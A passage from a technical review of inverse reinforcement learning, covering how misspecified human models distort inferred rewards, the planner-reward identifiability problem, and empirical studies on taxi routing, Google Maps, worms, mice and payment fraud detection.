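A coin-flipping demonstrator in the corridor shows why. Its true reward is constant and its discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. One reward that fits its behaviour perfectly gives −91 for entering cell 2 and +100 for leaving, since 0.91 × 100 = 91. At the true discount factor, the +100 contributes only 90, so an agent that maximises this reward avoids cell 2. Multiplying both values by a large enough factor, such as 1,000, makes the avoidance as strong as one likes. The distance between this reward and the constant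 one is exactly 0.5. Theorem 5 gives the same result for wrong transition probabilities, as in the earlier example with a reward of 300 for success and −700 for failure.

These are worst cases, and an algorithm would need some reason to return such a reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid the problem, and it does in the corridor, where the formula for $\hat R$ applies if the reward depends only on the cell. For the soft-optimal demonstrator with reward (0, 0, 1), assuming 0.91 instead of 0.9 gives about (0, −0.01, 0.98), which is a small error. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

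They also prove that if all rewards are possible, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to an estimate at almost the maximum distance from the truth. This result is less serious than it sounds because the distance ignores the size of the rewards. A soft-optimal agent that prefers one of two options by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in the observed frequency can reverse the estimated preference. The distance treats the reversed estimate as completely wrong, even though the agent is nearly indifferent between the options.

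Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they give conditions under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that the result requires a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that many of the proofs require strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the likelihood has a minimum curvature in every direction. The corridor with a state-only reward has a single best-fitting reward up to a constant, but a grid with a reward for every move does not.

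### Random and persistent mistakes

Perdikis (2023) tested MaxEnt IRL itself on imperfect demonstrations in a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*. The experiments used a 5×5 grid, with 200 trajectories per fit and 100 repeats per setting, and checked whether an agent that maximises the estimated reward ever reaches the goal.

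- With random actions, the demonstrator replaced its choice at each step by a random one with a fixed probability. The agent failed in 2 of 100 repeats when that probability was 0.7, and in 17 when it was 0.8.
- With persistent distortion, Perdikis changed some of the policy's action probabilities to a quarter, rescaled them, and used the same distorted policy for all 200 trajectories. Some repeats failed even when only 5% of the entries were changed.
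- With occasional bad trajectories, a share of the demonstrators took a wrong action on about half their steps. The agent always reached the goal, even when 80% of the trajectories were of this kind.

The persistent errors harmed behaviour the most, yet they changed the estimated rewards by at most about 35%, compared with 120% for random actions. Perdikis does not establish why. One possibility is that a demonstrator that keeps bumping into a wall in one cell inflates that cell's visit count. This would raise the estimated reward there, and an agent that maximises it may never leave the cell.

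Many wrong rewards also lead to the goal, so reaching it is weak evidence that an estimated reward is correct. Perdikis also compared the estimates with the reward fitted to clean demonstrations instead of the true reward, so the experiment shows how much the estimates change with noise but not how accurate they are.

The experiment did not include linear IRL, but we can work out its response to random actions. If an observer fills in the policy table with the demonstrator's most frequent action in each cell, the table will be correct given enough visits, apart from ties. This holds even when 70% of choices are random, because the best of four actions still appears 47.5% of the time and each of the others 17.5%. With few visits some entries will be wrong, and a single wrong entry was enough to ruin the corridor estimate. This method also fails when the demonstrator's usual choice is a mistake,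 as it is for the short-sighted demonstrator.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A systematic bias can be useful to an observer who knows about it. The corridor rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) both make an optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 go right everywhere. A more short-sighted agent, with a factor of 0.4, still leaves cell 1 under the first reward but stays there under the second, so an observer who knows the factor can tell the two rewards apart.

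Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how common this is. They simulated biased demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. A smaller discount factor or fewer planning steps makes the agent myopic. Raising the transition probabilities to a power and rescaling them gives it an illusion of control. Weighting each outcome's probability by the exponential of its value makes it optimistic. The 2008 MaxEnt formula distorts the probabilities of a coin toss in much the same way.

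The main test used 20 random worlds with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who knew the bias computed the exact probability of every candidate from trajectories of up to 30 steps. For every type of bias except distorted perception of gains and losses, some strength of the bias was more informative than rational behaviour. Strong optimism was the most informative. Many other strengths made inference worse, so the test does not show that bias usually helps.

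Chan and colleagues simulated a car merging into a lane between two others and varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. The observer had to identify which of four weights the driver put on speed. Complete certainty about the weight would be an information gain of 1.386 nats. They also fitted a single reward by approximate maximum likelihood and compared it with the true one.

| Planning horizon | Information gained | Cosine similarity to the true reward | True return from the estimate (optimum 1) |
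|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The most far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so its behavior revealed almost nothing about the weight. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake when their reward put enough weight on speed. The similarity figures are probably too high, because the fitting procedure started from the true weights.

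The result reverses when the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues repeated the inference assuming that every demonstrator was merely noisy, the estimates were often worse than the prior probabilities alone. In a gridworld, for instance, a myopic agent walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon, and the observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as large. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias gave much better estimates than assuming noise, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Treating one form of myopia as another also gave better estimates than assuming noise.

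### Wanting and planning cannot be separated by behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never be enough to estimate both the bias and the reward. They call the function from rewards to policies a planner. Every reward can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

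For the agent that always goes right in the corridor, the candidates include these:

- a planner that maximises the reward (0, 0, 1)
- a planner that minimises the reward (0, 0, −1)
- a planner that goes right whatever the reward, with a reward of zero
- a planner that considers only the next action, with a reward of 1 for going right in any cell.

Observing the demonstrator in more environments cannot separate the first two, because minimising the negative of a reward is the same as maximising the reward in every environment. This ambiguity is therefore worse than the ambiguity that remains under a correct model, which a second environment can often remove.

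Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the degenerate pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given any pair that fits the observed policy, one short instruction generates the policy, and a few more turn the policy into a degenerate pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a short instruction, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

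They also conjecture that the pair we would regard as correct is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic account of a person's biases has to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is informal and depends on what one counts as a reasonable description of a human being, but the sign reversal doesn't rely on it.

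Linear IRL and MaxEnt IRL both avoid the reversal by assuming that the demonstrator pursues reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they cannot be inferred from observation.

### How much has to be assumed

The main response to the impossibility result is to accept it and look for as few added assumptions as possible that avoid it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still permits the sign reversal, so they also assume either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

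They tested both methods on 14×14 grids with seven rewarded cells, using 8,000 demonstrated policies. The planner was a neural network that imitates value iteration. When the rewards for 7,000 of the policies were known, the network learned the demonstrator's bias from those policies and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. For comparison, they also used the same network to infer rewards under a fixed assumption that the demonstrator was optimal, or noisy in the single-action sense.

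The table shows the true reward earned by an agent that acted optimally for the estimated reward, as a percentage of the maximum true reward. Overconfident demonstrators overestimate the probability of each action's most likely outcome, and demonstrators who discount hyperbolically give in to nearby temptations they had not planned for.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisy | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, near-optimal start |
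|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Noisy and hyperbolic | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the bias did better on average than either fixed assumption. When Shah and colleagues left out the near-optimal start, the score fell from 86.4 to 2.6. Yet that version predicted the demonstrator's actions better on new grids with different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it got 72.4% of actions right, against 63.6% with the near-optimal start. It had learned how the demonstrator behaves but almost nothing about its reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

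The method in the "assume optimal" column is the closest of these to linear IRL, although it uses a neural network instead of a linear programme. It scores well when demonstrators are biased but consistent. Shah and colleagues suspect that such demonstrators still end up at the best cell, and that knowing its location is enough for a high score. Adding noise to the optimal or the overconfident demonstrator brings the score below 10%.

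The network's flexibility also lowers its score for optimal demonstrators. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact soft version of value iteration, that score rose to 98.1%, but the exact version scored only 8.7% on noisy demonstrators. This is odd, because a soft-optimal model should be able to account for a noisier agent by estimating smaller rewards. Shah and colleagues do not explain it. The fitting procedure may be at fault, or the difference between the single-action and soft-optimal models may matter more on these grids than it does in the corridor.

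The experiment is good evidence that modest assumptions can be enough when they are true. However, the demonstrators were simulated, and each used one planning method on every grid. Shah and colleagues regard that as a strong assumption about people, who may have different habits for different tasks. The assumption that some of the rewards are known is no easier to satisfy. Chan and colleagues point out that experimenters who collect examples of people's behaviour paired with their rewards must first work out those rewards, and if they misjudge people's biases in doing so, they cannot detect the mistake from the data.

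## Studies of real behaviour, where the true reward is unknown

Without a true reward for comparison, researchers judge an estimated reward by how well it predicts recordings that were not used to fit it. This test detects overfitting, and usually a model that badly misdescribes how people choose, but it can't detect a wrong reward that predicts the same behaviour as the right one.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

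In the study by Ziebart and colleagues, 25 drivers covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the approximately 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the reward to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

A route has 22 features. Most are the miles it covers, broken down by road type, speed and number of lanes. The others count how often it goes straight on, left, right, hard left or hard right. Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

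| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum-margin planning searches for costs under which the recorded route has a lower total cost than every alternative by a margin. The researchers used the action model, the model of single actions described earlier, in two ways.

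MaxEnt IRL did best on every measure, by small but statistically significant margins. It matched about one percentage point more of the distance than the better action variant, and about 165 more trips at the 90% level. A travel-time rule not fitted to the drivers' behaviour matches 72% of the distance.

The gap in log probability is larger, at 1.06, which means that MaxEnt IRL typically assigned the real route nearly three times the probability that the action model did. Some of this gap may arise because MaxEnt IRL was restricted to a set of reasonably good routes, which left more probability for each of them than if bad routes had been included.

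These probabilities also make it possible to guess where a cab is going. If it has driven from $A$ to $B$, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a destination $d$ as

$$P(d \mid A\to B) \propto P(d)\,\frac{Z_{B\to d}}{Z_{A\to d}},$$

where $P(d)$ is how common the destination is and $Z_{X\to d}$ is the partition function over routes from $X$ to $d$. A cab that heads west makes every eastern destination more expensive to reach, which lowers the ratio for those destinations.

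Ziebart and colleagues converted the weights into seconds to make them readable, setting a mile of interstate at about 55 seconds, the time it takes at 65 miles per hour. On this scale, each road segment carries a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds in addition to its other penalties. Forty extra segments therefore deter a driver about as much as an extra mile of interstate.

The 1.4 seconds could reflect either a dislike of complicated routes or time lost at junctions, because the features don't include traffic lights. Some of the preferences may also belong to the passengers, who can ask for a particular route. The prediction scores don't help to separate these explanations. The action model's estimated rewards rest on a different assumption about how drivers choose, yet they predict almost as well, so accuracy gives little reason to believe one set of rewards over the other.

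### Taxi drivers in Porto

Snoswell and colleagues repeated the exercise in Porto with their exact algorithm. They kept 19,359 trips from 1.7 million recordings of 442 taxis, and used 70% of the trips for fitting and 30% for testing. The road network had 292,604 segments. Each of the 14 features was the distance driven on roads with a particular number of lanes, road type, speed limit or toll status. The table gives medians over the test trips. Feature distance is the size of the difference between the feature totals of the predicted and real routes.

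| Model | Route distance matched | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | 64.3% | 0.840 km |
| Shortest route | 50.5% | 0.995 km |
| 2008 algorithm | 31.4% | 178 km |
| Random weights | 27.1% | 220 km |

The exact algorithm's lead over the shortest route is much larger than any lead in Pittsburgh. The two have similar feature distances, though, so a route can have nearly the right mix of roads and still follow the wrong roads for half its length.

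The 2008 algorithm barely beat random weights, and its figure of 178 km is strange for trips of at most 29 km. Each kilometre of a route counts towards four features, so the feature totals of a route of $L$ km have a size of at most $2L$. The predicted route must therefore have been at least 60 km long for at least half of the test trips. The fitted weights evidently favoured enormous detours. Transitions on a road network are deterministic, so both algorithms were trying to fit the same model, and the fault lies in the computation rather than in the maximum-entropy assumption. In Pittsburgh, the restriction to reasonably good routes would have excluded such detours.

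### Google Maps

The largest test is on Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) fitted rewards to 110 million routes on a road network of 200 million states. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. The baseline was the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, their best method matched 49.6% of driving routes, compared with 42.8% for the baseline, a relative gain of about 16%. The relative gain was about 24% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in some places.

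The people in the data were navigating with Google Maps. Many were presumably following its suggestions, so the recorded routes partly reflect what the app already recommended.

Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine cities, using four forms of reward. The linear reward is a weighted sum of features, and the per-link reward has a separate parameter for every link in the road network. The table gives the percentage of driving routes matched exactly. The hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7% in these cities.

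| Method | Linear | Per link | Neural network | Network plus per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARCH | 42.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Single-action model | 45.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 45.2 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 50.3 |

The last method, which is new, plans the first few moves with the soft maximum of MaxEnt IRL and assumes that the driver takes the single best route after that. A horizon of ten moves gave the best routes and trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing all the nearby options and approximating beyond them. The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this claim about psychology. The best version leads MaxEnt IRL by 0.2 percentage points, and the paper's threshold for significance was a p-value of 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05.

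The form of the reward mattered much more than the model of how people choose routes. With MaxEnt IRL, going from the linear to the per-link reward added four percentage points, but the extra parameters also learned things unrelated to people's preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a good route as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. The fitted reward compensated with a large bonus for driving through the gate. The bonus doesn't reflect a preference for the gate, and it would make no sense if the map were fixed. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that are not the users' true preferences.

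The scores also conflict. For MaxEnt IRL, the per-link reward, which has more parameters, matched more routes than the linear one, but it lowered the average log probability of the real routes from −4.4 to −26.7. A minority of routes to which the model gave almost no probability could cause this drop. Neither score shows which reward is closer to the drivers' own.

Barnes and colleagues fitted a separate reward for each region and found that each predicted less well in the other regions. They attribute this to local preferences. That may be right, but driving conditions on two-lane roads with the same speed limit may also differ between Cairo and Cologne.

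### Worms and mice

In animal experiments, the researcher can control part of what the animal wants. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied the worm *C. elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. These worms seek a temperature at which they grew up with food and avoid one at which they starved. The researchers kept worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. They defined a worm's state as the temperature and its rate of change, because a worm can't sense where it is on the plate.

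Their method is a close relative of MaxEnt IRL. A worm that makes no effort keeps moving roughly as before, with probability $p(s'\mid s)$ of reaching state $s'$ next. Steering away from this passive movement has a cost, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best behaviour is then

$$\pi(s'\mid s)\propto p(s'\mid s)\,e^{v(s')},\qquad e^{v(s)} = e^{r(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,e^{v(s')},$$

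where $r$ is the reward and $v$ the value. The second equation has the same form as the 2008 backward pass, which lets the agent influence the outcome of a random transition. That was absurd for a coin toss, but it is reasonable for a worm that steers its own body.

For fed worms, the estimated value was highest at a steady 20°C. For starved worms, it was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures. Both results agree with how the researchers had treated the worms, information the fitting procedure did not use. In another group, Yamaguchi and colleagues destroyed the AFD neurons, which signal changes in temperature. These worms moved toward the cold, and the value estimated for them no longer depended on how fast the temperature was changing.

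This is better evidence than a prediction score, though the peak at 20°C was an easy test. Fed worms gather near that temperature, so counting them would have found it too. The result for the AFD neurons is more impressive because a count of positions could not have produced it. All these comparisons concern the value $v$, which combines a state's reward with the future rewards expected from it, and not the reward alone. It would also have been useful to raise worms at several temperatures and see whether the peak moved.

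A similar check is possible for thirsty mice in a maze, because the location of the water is known. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) analyses ten mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. One end point supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. The model assumes that a mouse switches between several rewards, and the researchers settled on three, partly because a fourth barely improved predictions of held-out behaviour. Under one of them, the best policy leads from the entrance to the water. Since the experimenters chose where to put the water, its location is independent evidence for this reward. There is no known location to check the third reward against, which the paper interprets as exploration.

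### Payment fraud

Commercial users often care more about whether a reward is useful than whether it is true. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from fraudsters' payments at Ant International, a digital payment company. A trajectory is a series of payments, and each action sets the card, device, amount, waiting time and other details of the next payment. The reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which depend on what has just happened, such as changing cards but not devices after a rejection. As in MaxEnt IRL, a feature's weight rises when the feature appears more often in real fraudsters' payments than in the model's.

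He and colleagues checked the result in three ways.

- They generated artificial fraud with the fitted policy and added it to the training data of the company's fraud detector. The share of all fraud that the detector placed among the riskiest 2% of cases rose by 1.6 percentage points. Repeating real examples of fraud raised it by 1.1 points, and artificial fraud from a policy that merely copied recorded actions lowered it by 0.4.
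- In a 30-day live test, the same share rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. The system caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented US$9,738 in losses.
- The reward drew attention to a pattern of rapid retries after rejections, with different cards and the same amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of fraudulent trajectories and 0.25% of legitimate ones.

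The comparison suggests that fitting a reward helped more than copying old examples, although copying alone produced most of the gain in the first test. But two of the other three detectors became worse at the same task, one of them only marginally.

The fitted reward is for tactics, such as retrying with another card, and none of these checks concerns what fraudsters want, which is presumably money. If the company changed its system so that retrying never worked, fraudsters would probably stop doing it, but an agent with the fitted reward would continue. The weights therefore describe habits under the current rules, which matters little if the company can refit the reward to new data.

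### Checks that test the reward

Most studies still check the rewards they infer by predicting behaviour. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, inferred rewards for mice that hunted crickets and mice that learned a labyrinth. Their models predicted held-out actions and also generated long stretches of realistic behaviour. Generating long stretches is the harder test because small errors build up, but a model that copied the animals' policy well could pass it without inferring any reward.

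Changing the environment is a better test. As the theory of transfer showed, rewards that fit equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another, and a copied policy has no way to adapt. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* gives an example with a simulated agent in a maze, whose inferred reward can be used to predict its new path after the walls are moved. The taxi studies are a mild version of this test, because a trip to a new destination is a slightly different decision problem. A stronger version would fit the reward to trips before a bridge closure and predict the same drivers' detours afterwards. The regional test in Google Maps is harder to interpret because it changed the drivers along with the roads.

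Even a perfect forecast of the detours would not fully determine the reward. Suppose the penalty for every link into a neighbourhood rose by the equivalent of ten seconds of driving, and the penalty for every link out of it fell by the same amount. The total penalty would change equally for all routes between the same two points, so drivers would choose the same routes as before, whichever bridges were open. A per-link reward can therefore predict routes well everywhere and still be wrong about individual roads.

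Asking people about their preferences can settle some questions that their behaviour leaves open. Because the Pittsburgh costs are in seconds, one could ask the drivers how long a detour they would accept to avoid a hard left turn and compare their answers with the estimate. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, though, because people may be unable to state their own weights, as Abbeel and Ng believed of themselves. Drivers would probably find it easier to choose between two specific routes than to answer questions about weights.

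The most direct check is to impose a reward, like the water in the labyrinth, and see whether the method finds it, because the researcher then knows part of the answer without inferring it from behaviour. A new road toll would allow the same check with drivers, since the estimated cost of that road should rise by about the amount of the toll. But an experimenter controls only where the water is, not how much a mouse wants it at a given moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) points out that a mouse that has just drunk is more likely to look for something else, so a method that finds a constant reward at the water port misjudges the mouse's thirst for much of the night, even though it locates the reward correctly.
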